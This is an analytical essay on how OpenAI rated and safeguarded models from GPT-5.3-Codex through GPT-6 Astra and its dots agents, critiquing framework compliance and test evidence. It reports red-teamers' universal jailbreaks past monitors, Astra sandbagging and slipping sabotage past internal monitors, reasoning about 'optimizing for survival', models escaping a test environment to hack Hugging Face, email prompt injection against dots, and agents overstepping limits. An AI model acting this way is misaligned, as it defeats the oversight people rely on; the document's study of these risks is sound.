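These results are hard to reconcile with those from OpenAI's cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex was well ahead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Perhaps OpenAI's scenarios reward the long, persistent work that GPT-5.3-Codex is good at, and Irregular's separate challenges mostly don't, though that wouldn't explain the CyScenarioBench results. Either way, someone who wanted help with a single step of an attack had little reason to prefer the model designated High. The designation mattered more for someone who wanted to automate a whole operation.

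The gap in coverage lasted a month. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March, in ChatGPT and over the API, and called it the first general-purpose model with mitigations for High capability in cybersecurity. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on both the cyber range and CVE-Bench, so a model didn't have to beat the coding agent to get the safeguards.

### Safeguards against misuse

Deciding what to block is harder in cybersecurity than in biology, because defenders and attackers do much the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone who intends to break into it.

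OpenAI therefore sorts requests into three groups. Low-risk dual use covers ordinary and educational security work. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation and large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include stealing credentials and deploying malware on other people's systems. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with the first group, withhold the riskiest details in the second, and refuse the third. It had trained GPT-5.2-Codex along similar lines before any High designation. GPT-5.3-Codex followed the policy more closely than GPT-5.2-Codex did, but slightly less closely than GPT-5.2 Thinking.

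A two-stage monitor, modelled on the one for ChatGPT agent, checked prompts, tool calls and answers. Its first stage caught over 90% of material about cybersecurity. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second stage caught 77.8% of the prompts and 88.8% of the answers that it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were real problems. The biology monitor's flags had been right far more often on its own difficult set. OpenAI acknowledged that so many false alarms could delay it in finding a real attacker.

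Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI used other measures besides blocking. The monitor could send risky requests to a less capable model, and it added to a running record of each account's behaviour. Depending on that record, OpenAI might warn a user, cut off the more advanced abilities, or ban the account after review.

Red-teamers found many ways past the monitor. In one campaign, they spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete and fourteen partial ones. In another, which took 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex despite these results, arguing that they showed how much effort an attacker would need and that its other safeguards would catch people who got past the monitor.

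The first campaign averaged about 230 hours per complete jailbreak, but OpenAI noted that the more skilled groups were much faster. The UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours of manual work to develop a universal jailbreak that fitted in a single message. With up to 200 tries, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests. That many tries should attract attention, so the defence depended heavily on OpenAI noticing the account and acting in time.

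OpenAI also had to protect the weights. The GPT-5.3-Codex card describes measures against theft of the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from the previous July. OpenAI presumably forgot to update this text, but it gives little reason to think that the new designation changed how OpenAI secured the weights.

### Trusted access for defenders

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave vetted people more help with cybersecurity, on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. It had mentioned a pilot of trusted access for defenders in its December card for GPT-5.2-Codex. Anyone who logged in could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced abilities at first, but people who often made high-risk dual-use requests then had to verify their identity to keep them. Approved uses included penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, and taking malware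 apart to see how it works. Members could still lose access if they kept asking for harmful actions.

Researchers who needed a more capable or more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only tier, and OpenAI set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work. By April, it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4, to refuse legitimate security work less often and to help analyse software without its source code. How much help people could get from models in the same family then depended on who they were.

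### What stayed in Codex and what reached the API

Some of the protections existed only in the Codex product. When Codex ran in the cloud, it worked in an isolated container with no network access by default. On a user's computer, it ran in a sandbox that stopped it from using the network or editing files outside the current project. Users could loosen these limits, and Irregular switched them off for its tests. The limits protect users from accidents and from malicious instructions hidden in files, but they do little to stop a user who wants to attack someone else. GPT-5.2-Codex had the same sandbox, so the sandbox wasn't a response to the High designation.

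OpenAI also made the model available only inside Codex and not over the API, according to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the launch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back full API access because it would let people automate the model at scale. This restricted the route that worried OpenAI most, but only temporarily. OpenAI was already planning an API release in which developers could use the safety identifiers it had introduced with GPT-5.

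With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had to make the system work on every surface:

| Safeguard | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking over the API |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Part of the model | Part of the model |
| Sandbox | On by default, but users can loosen it | Developers choose the tools and the environment |
| Monitor | Can send risky requests to a weaker model | No longer switches models, but can block messages for some customers |
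| Account action | Applies to the logged-in user | Applies to the developer, or to one end user if the developer supplies an identifier |
| Trusted access | Lets frequent high-risk users keep advanced abilities | Also exempts customers from some message blocks |

The message blocks apply where OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data and the customer hasn't joined the trusted access scheme. Elsewhere, OpenAI monitors use and acts against malicious users afterwards. The difference makes sense because OpenAI can't later investigate conversations it hasn't kept. However, OpenAI could automatically block a harmful request on one surface but only review the same request later on another, even though the model is the same.

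### The Midas Project's complaint

The safeguards described so far all concern misuse by outsiders. For models treated as High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires the misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", whether or not the public can use the model, because such a model might be able to get around the company's own controls. When the second version of the framework appeared, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed this attention to internal use but warned that OpenAI hadn't specified how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

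OpenAI did not have these safeguards fully in place for GPT-5.3-Codex. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring couldn't prevent harm. OpenAI admitted that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. In a note near the end of the card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High capability in cybersecurity and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction.

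The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and thereby breaching SB 53, a California law that since January 2026 has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quoted OpenAI as "confident in our compliance". The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no long-range autonomy, citing proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

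The framework's wording gives OpenAI's reading some support. It introduces the danger that High capability in cybersecurity poses to OpenAI's own controls with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A model that can hack but can't work alone for long is much less likely to escape or sabotage research, so it would be reasonable to require the safeguards only for models that can do both.

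But the condition appears only in the description of the risk, not in the safeguards column. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it has enough protection against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI should have assessed the safeguards and argued that the model lacked autonomy as part of that assessment. If a lack of autonomy removed the requirement altogether, there would be little reason to list it.

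Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reached the same conclusion. Her article draws on the Midas Project's tracker, so it isn't an independent view of the dispute, but she is right that no outside body exists to settle such a question before a model is released.

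Even on OpenAI's reading, it is unclear whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The evidence OpenAI published is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, and OpenAI's definition is demanding, since it includes tricking people where an attack requires it. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

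OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't properly test for it. A consistently precautionary approach would have led OpenAI to put the misalignment safeguards in place, or at least to delay large-scale internal use until it had a better test.

OpenAI also wrote that it had no evidence yet of a tendency towards this kind of misalignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour. But it also found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on tests of its knowledge, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. This is some evidence of the problem the safeguards are meant to address, though it is far from an attempt to escape.

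In March, OpenAI repeated its position for GPT-5.4 Thinking, adding that similar models had shown limited ability to stay coherent and keep to a goal when its staff used them. The dispute returned in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The hack makes OpenAI's exception hard to apply to the later models, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

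No regulator has publicly ruled on the complaint. In February, the California attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and Nolan's July article mentions no penalty. OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework, but version 2, which contains the disputed wording, still appears to be in force.

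## GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026: a fast model rated by settings its users did not get

On 5 May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for all ChatGPT users. It was the first of the company's fast "Instant" models to receive a High designation, which covered both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), calls Instant "the daily driver for hundreds of millions of people", so the designation applied to a product with far more users than the coding agent designated earlier. But the cybersecurity rating came from tests at a reasoning level those users did not get.

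### The earlier Instant models

The Instant models succeeded gpt-5-main, the fast model that OpenAI left out of its biology designation in August 2025. For the next nine months, it was hard to tell from OpenAI's safety reports whether the fast models had a designation.

| Fast model | Released | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | August 2025 | OpenAI named only gpt-5-thinking as High | Below High |
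| GPT-5.1 Instant | November 2025 | OpenAI called "GPT-5.1" High without separating the two models | No plausible chance of High |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | OpenAI named only GPT-5.2 Thinking, but also called "this launch" High | No plausible chance of High |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | March 2026 | No statement | No statement |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | High | High |

In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology, as it had done for GPT-5. The addendum covers both models, so the statement, taken literally, includes Instant. However, OpenAI had not clearly designated all of GPT-5 as High risk, and a month later it described its November decision on GPT-5.1 as one about gpt-5.1-thinking.

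GPT-5.1 Instant also gained the ability to decide when to think before responding. If OpenAI had designated the Thinking model because it reasoned, the fast model was no longer clearly exempt from the same designation.

In December, OpenAI named gpt-5.2-thinking as the High model, then wrote that "these models" remained on the cusp of the biology threshold. Its comments on the individual threshold tests are all about the Thinking model.

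OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) is only three pages long and has no section on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that its safety approach was largely the same as for GPT-5.2 Instant, but the document covering that model doesn't clearly rate it either. There was also no GPT-5.3 Thinking whose assessment could have been used instead. Biology appears once, in a table of tests for disallowed content, where the model got a perfect score. That score is evidence of how the model behaved in those conversations, but little evidence of what it could do for someone who got past its refusals.

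In May 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant was its first Instant model designated High. The November and December designations must therefore have covered only the Thinking models, and ChatGPT's default model had no High designation until then. Paying users could keep choosing GPT-5.3 Instant for another three months.

The framework may have allowed OpenAI to leave GPT-5.3 Instant unassessed, since it exempts releases with no plausible chance of reaching a threshold. But OpenAI had made that judgment in writing about earlier models, and could have done the same in March in one sentence.

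### High effort in the tests, low effort in ChatGPT

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests at "xhigh" effort to find the model's maximum capability, but released the model at low effort. At xhigh, GPT-5.5 Instant closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, which already had High safeguards, and OpenAI cited this as its reason for the designation.

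GPT-5.5 Instant scored between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking on both the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench. The models' differences showed on the cyber range, OpenAI's set of simulated networks, which had thirteen scenarios this time.

| Scenario | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a permitted channel for controlling a captured machine | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
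| Learn the network's detection rules and evade them | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Get past a firewall with stolen credentials | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Find a leaked token and use it to move through the network | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Forge a certificate and redirect traffic | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The other eight | All pass | All pass | All pass | All pass |
| Scenarios passed, out of 13 | 10 (76.9%) | 9 (69.2%) | 12 (92.3%) | 10 (76.9%) |

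GPT-5.5 Instant therefore tied with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to which OpenAI had given a cybersecurity designation, three months earlier. The percentages make the gaps look bigger than they are, because each scenario is worth 7.7 points. GPT-5.5 Instant scored one scenario higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking and two lower than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

GPT-5.5 Instant never solved the basic exercise in controlling a captured machine, but it did solve an expanded version with an unstable connection and an extra machine in the way. Something other than ability may have caused the failure on the basic one. OpenAI calls GPT-5.5 Instant "significantly less capable" than GPT-5.5 Thinking because it does poorly on long tasks. That may well be true, but two scenarios out of thirteen are limited evidence for it.

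### Closer to a rule about the weights

OpenAI's elicitation rule could mean either the highest settings a product offers or the highest the model's weights allow. OpenAI applied the rule to GPT-5.5 Instant in the second sense. If it had used the product's highest settings, it would have tested the model at low effort and might have rated it below High.

Rating the model at a higher effort setting than its users got makes the designation much less dependent on the product. If OpenAI had decided in June to let Instant think for longer, it would not have needed a new cybersecurity designation, because it had already rated the model at a higher setting. This approach also makes better sense of the security controls, because a thief who copied the weights could change the effort setting, and a rating at low effort would have understated what the stolen model could do.

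Even at xhigh effort, Instant did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking, which suggests that they are different models, so this is still not quite a rule about one set of weights in two products. OpenAI was also as imprecise as ever about what it was designating, referring to "this launch" and "this deployment" as well as the model.

One reasonable objection to rating a product by a setting that nobody can select is that the resulting safeguards can trouble users for little benefit. Monitors sometimes interrupt harmless work, and with hundreds of millions of users, even a low rate of false alarms annoys many people. If Instant at low effort is no better at hacking than its predecessor, those interruptions do little to reduce risk.

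How strong this objection is depends on what Instant can do at low effort, but OpenAI reported cybersecurity results only at higher effort. Those results give readers a rough idea of how dangerous the model could be, but not of how dangerous it was at the settings used in ChatGPT.

However, the low setting is probably a weaker barrier than it sounds. OpenAI warned that better prompting, longer runs or different scaffolding could draw out more capability than its tests did. It also offered the model to developers through the API, under the name chat-latest. A developer can split an attack into small steps, have the model write out its working, and call it again whenever it fails. This could close some, but not all, of the gap with a slower model, and fast models tend to be cheap to call repeatedly. Rating the model at its maximum may overstate the risk, but that seems safer than understating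 it.

OpenAI ran no tests in its third risk area, AI self-improvement. It reasoned that Instant must also be below High because it was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence. This inference is reasonable when the stronger model is well below the threshold, but less safe when it is close, because a weaker model can still be better at some tasks. In 2025, for example, gpt-5-thinking-mini beat the full model at simulated network attacks.

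### What did the biology rating rest on?

OpenAI gave a reason for its cybersecurity rating and named a model for comparison. It gave no reason for treating the launch as High in biology, and the tests it described don't clearly support that rating.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant's result |
|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Above the expert baseline of 22.1% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | Below the expert baseline of 54% |
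| Tacit knowledge | Just above the experts' consensus of 80% if refusals count as correct answers, and below it if they don't |
| TroubleshootingBench | Below the expert baseline of 36.4%, and below all the models in the comparison |

Only the virology result is a clear pass, and every model in that comparison passed. The TroubleshootingBench result is the hardest to reconcile with the designation. Its questions come from scientists' own unpublished procedures, so of the four tests it comes closest to measuring the unwritten knowledge a novice would lack. Its baseline is the 80th-percentile expert score, a demanding standard, but Instant also scored lowest among the models.

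OpenAI had also designated ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking on thin evidence, but in those cases it admitted that it had no definitive evidence and explained why it was acting anyway. It did neither for GPT-5.5 Instant in May. It also didn't specify the reasoning effort used in the biology tests, so it isn't clear whether the scores show Instant's best performance or something closer to what users got.

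The most likely explanation is that OpenAI extended the precaution from the rest of the family. GPT-5.5 Thinking was already rated High in biology, the safeguards existed, and the cybersecurity rating meant that OpenAI had to put monitors around Instant anyway. Adding the biology safeguards would have taken little extra work. If that was the reasoning, I think it was good policy but not a finding about GPT-5.5 Instant's capabilities, and OpenAI could have applied the same reasoning to GPT-5.3 Instant in March.

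### Half the protection was outside the model

The designation mattered most for the safeguards. OpenAI measured how often each model responded safely to risky biology requests with no safeguards beyond its training. After seeing Instant's results, OpenAI reran the two synthetic sets with its automatic monitors on.

| Test set | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
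| Real conversations, model alone | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| Easy synthetic requests, model alone | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.944 |
| Easy synthetic requests, with monitors | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| Hard synthetic requests, model alone | 0.894 | 0.813 | 0.481 |
| Hard synthetic requests, with monitors | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.923 |

On the hard set, GPT-5.5 Instant alone gave an unsafe response about 52% of the time. Adding the monitors cut that to about 8%, stopping roughly 85% of the model's failures. The hard set is highly adversarial, and an unsafe response may be an over-detailed answer to a dual-use question rather than a recipe for a weapon. On real conversations, the model did nearly as well as the other models.

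Even so, the layers of defence had become very uneven. If a hard request got past the monitors, GPT-5.4 Thinking would still have responded safely nine times in ten, but GPT-5.5 Instant only about half the time. Red-teamers had repeatedly found ways past OpenAI's monitors on earlier models. OpenAI's own tests also suggested that GPT-5.5 Instant was easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.3 Instant, although the company called those results directional and not definitive.

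Refusal training applies wherever the model is used, but a monitor works only where OpenAI has turned it on. In OpenAI's own products in August 2025, the monitor's stated coverage did not include virus questions sent to the fast model, gpt-5-main. The May 2026 designation closed this gap, which was serious if gpt-5-main handled hard requests much as GPT-5.5 Instant does.

The weakness was specific to biology. On OpenAI's cybersecurity test sets, Instant on its own responded properly 97.8% of the time on real data and every time on synthetic data, better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on both. So a fast model can learn to follow a safety policy. OpenAI doesn't explain why this one learned the biology policy much less well.

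### GPT-5.6: one rating, different safeguards

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) covered a family of three models, Sol (the flagship), Terra (a cheaper model) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). OpenAI treated all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It said this was the first time that "smaller and faster members of a model family" had received a High designation, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5 Instant's earlier High designation unless Instant was faster but not smaller.

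This time OpenAI explained the biology rating. The family exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests, two of which may have become too easy to tell models apart, so OpenAI applied the designation as a precaution. It added that laboratory studies with real participants might change the conclusion. By the same count, GPT-5.5 Instant would have exceeded the threshold on at most two tests.

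In cybersecurity, Sol, Terra and Luna all passed OpenAI's High threshold on a harder set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges. Sol solved 96.7%, Terra came second, and Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI also published curves showing how scores change with reasoning effort, which were missing for GPT-5.5 Instant.

To rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity, OpenAI tested Sol on widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. Sol found promising flaws but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI applied this result to Terra and Luna too because they were weaker on simpler tests. The inference looks sound here, though Sol doesn't lead the family on every test, and Terra had the best score of the three on tacit knowledge in biology. In its preview of the family, OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every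 way a model may be used or combined with ...".

The safeguards then varied by model:

| | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation classifiers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe responses to severe biology requests, model alone | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| Safe responses to dual-use biology requests, model alone | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.926 |

An activation classifier monitors the numbers inside the model while it writes. If they resemble the patterns that come before harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model, and it used them only for Sol and Terra. Luna's own refusals were about as good as the others', so it did not share GPT-5.5 Instant's weakness.

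Tailoring safeguards this way keeps the rating simple and puts the differences where they are easier to justify. It assumes that an attacker who switches to the less protected model loses enough capability to offset the missing layer of protection. OpenAI's results support this assumption for hacking. But OpenAI didn't break down by model its figures for how much the monitoring system catches, so outsiders can't check how much protection Luna lost. In addition, the jailbreak test that OpenAI describes in most detail targeted Sol.

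In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna to replace GPT-5.5 Instant, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. Two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were now in use, and the product determined which one a person got. OpenAI assessed the August versions separately, rated both High in biology and cybersecurity, and gave them the same safeguards as the July release.

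## GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: a Critical rating for the model, with access limits by product

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had designated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had announced its High designations at launches, so it could describe them loosely as applying to "this launch". The Critical rating instead began as a warning almost four weeks before Astra's release, and changed how OpenAI's own staff could use the model.

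### From a warning to a finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, "one of our upcoming models". It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

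OpenAI had designated ChatGPT agent, gpt-5-thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. It had more direct evidence for Astra. Its experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser, some standard research tools and a goal, then supervised it without offering ideas or steering it. Astra ran at the "Ultra" effort setting and could delegate work to up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it broke the security of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol had never produced a complete exploit in OpenAI's campaigns of this kind.

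Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. That score may overstate its ability, because OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, while GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, succeeded at most 5.5% of the time.

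Irregular, the company that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. But neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

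OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described successes against two, and Irregular found none. That Astra could succeed against many is an inference, but a fairly safe one, given how quickly it got through both and how few people can do the same work. Waiting for proof would also have meant running a dangerous model for longer without the protections.

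### A rating that starts before there is a product

OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. On 7 August, no public app or agent ran on Astra, so OpenAI had no product to designate. But someone could already have stolen the weights, or the model could have attacked an outside system during a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face in July.

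During development, "the model" is a somewhat imprecise unit for a designation, because training keeps changing the weights and developers save many intermediate copies, called checkpoints. A designation that covered only one checkpoint would lapse with the next round of training. OpenAI avoided this by applying its new controls to "higher-capability models and associated activities", and it later wrote of "Astra-based" and "Astra-class" models. The designation therefore covered a line of related checkpoints and the work that staff did with them.

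The controls included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and encryption of the checkpoints. OpenAI also monitored every internal use of Astra with tools. The monitors read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) and could page a person to stop the work. This monitoring was a big change from February, when OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact. New checkpoints had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and then went through a period of restricted use before becoming widely available as coding agents.

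The monitoring layer was weaker than it looked. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the internal monitors. OpenAI found that Astra controlled the content of its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also broke fewer security restrictions when nobody asked it to, so the evasion tests mainly show what would happen if the model's training failed, which is the situation the monitors are meant for.

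### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI's framework committed it to halting development of any Critical model until it had specified the safeguards. What it reports doing in the summer of 2026 was more selective:

| Date | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | It pauses some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continues smaller-scale work under stricter controls. |
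| 7 August | It pauses internal work with Astra that doesn't yet meet its new security requirements. |
| 28 August | It restarts a large reinforcement learning run that it had held back for longer. |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical and is still holding back some smaller experimental runs. |
| 3 September | It releases Astra. |

The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, not to the Critical rating, and OpenAI used it to harden its training systems. After 7 August, OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new requirements, so staff could keep developing Astra wherever their work met them.

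Whether this complied with the framework depends on when Astra counted as Critical. If the date was 1 September, OpenAI can argue that it had already specified its safeguards and had nothing left to halt. But at the High threshold, OpenAI had repeatedly treated "cannot rule out" as enough to trigger the requirements. By that standard, the commitment applied from 7 August, when OpenAI wrote that it was still "implementing" the stricter controls.

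OpenAI could reasonably reply that the framework required it to *specify* the safeguards before continuing, and that a list of controls is a specification of sorts. Stopping all non-compliant work also achieves much of what a full halt would. But neither the August post nor the September one mentions the commitment to halt, says when the Critical standard was complete, or identifies the kind of attacker the encryption should keep out. Stein-Perlman had made that last complaint about ChatGPT agent a year earlier. Outsiders can see that OpenAI accepted real delays, but they can't check whether it slowed down enough to keep its promise.

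### What different users got

OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, but it restricted the cybersecurity work most people could do with it. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the general version would review code for security problems and write patches, but would refuse to create even a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. A small group of testers got the more advanced abilities first.

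Other defenders were to get access later through Daybreak, the newer name for the Trusted Access for Cyber scheme that OpenAI launched alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Its two tiers are Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks such as penetration testing. Blue access to Astra began with a limited set of organisations. Individual members who don't turn on extra account security get the standard version.

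OpenAI measured how often each model completed two kinds of security work under the two levels of access:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra was about 38 times as likely to complete a proof of concept under Daybreak Blue as under standard access. Standard users got slightly less of this help from Astra, which was rated Critical, than from a model rated High, so OpenAI gave the benefit of Astra's extra ability mostly to people it had vetted. Daybreak Blue also had limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, many of which were outside the tier's intended scope.

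OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal policy to accounts that seem high-risk, which blocks most of the dual-use help that other users can get. In ordinary use, the cybersecurity help Astra gives therefore depends more on who is asking than on which app they are using.

These figures cover people who ask openly, but a determined attacker would try to trick the model. Astra resisted this considerably better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without outside safeguards, it refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI selected prompts that had worked on older models, but half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training.

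One safeguard still varied by interface: the monitor that checks whether the model is acting outside its instructions. OpenAI ran this monitor on Astra in ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API, which is for developers. It didn't run it in the Chat Completions API, another developer interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests to the Responses API aren't linked to earlier ones. The monitor could check those individually and send an alert, but it couldn't connect them into a complete task or pause the conversation. The separate misuse monitor covered all conversations.

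On 22 September, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and rated both High in cybersecurity, below Astra's Critical rating. This time it had published results that justified the difference. On a test of breaking software similar to what OpenAI uses internally, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, while Sol and Luna succeeded against one each. Sol and Luna received the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

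### Dots: an inherited rating and a separate launch decision

A week later, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work, delegates tasks to subagents, and follows up by text message, email or Slack. A time budget guides how long it works.

OpenAI did not rate the capabilities of dots separately in the appendix it added to Astra's card. It wrote that dots run on a model it treats as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, and referred readers to Astra's results. It wrote a separate Safeguards Report for dots, however. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch. Using the model's risk designation but making a separate risk decision for the product fits the most sensible reading of the framework.

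The new tests mostly concerned whether Astra would still behave well when it worked for a long time without supervision. An agent that reads someone's email all day will encounter messages designed to hijack it. OpenAI gave dots 100 simulated inboxes, each with 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks, and recorded no successful attacks. Emails in the same inbox are not independent, so the 16,600 attacks do not count as 16,600 independent tests. Counting inboxes instead, no successes in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per inbox. Another 2,638 attempts, in which the attacking model refined its emails after each failure, were also unsuccessful.

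Human red-teamers found problems, and OpenAI tightened the rules on when a dot must ask for permission in response. This fixed the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested. OpenAI launched with some known vulnerabilities, reasoning that they took a lot of setup and were hard to reproduce.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra was more likely to try to get around a warning when it had more time. Simulated time limits ranged from four minutes to a year. The rate was 17.2% at four minutes and 15.0% at a year, so longer limits did not appear to make such attempts more common. OpenAI noted that the year-long setting was unlike anything in training and that Astra may have engaged less with the task. In another test, the environment changed partway through a job. Dots responded properly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permissions explicitly changed.

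The least reassuring result came from giving a dot several tasks in a row, each with different limits that it had to work out from context. It overstepped moderately in 8.6% of samples with seven tasks and 19.7% with twelve. If every task carried the same independent risk, the second figure would be about 14%, so the risk per task may grow as tasks accumulate, though some of the difference could be chance. None of the violations was severe, and OpenAI's examples are mild, such as an unrequested edit to a shared document. But a dot that works for months will do far more than twelve tasks.

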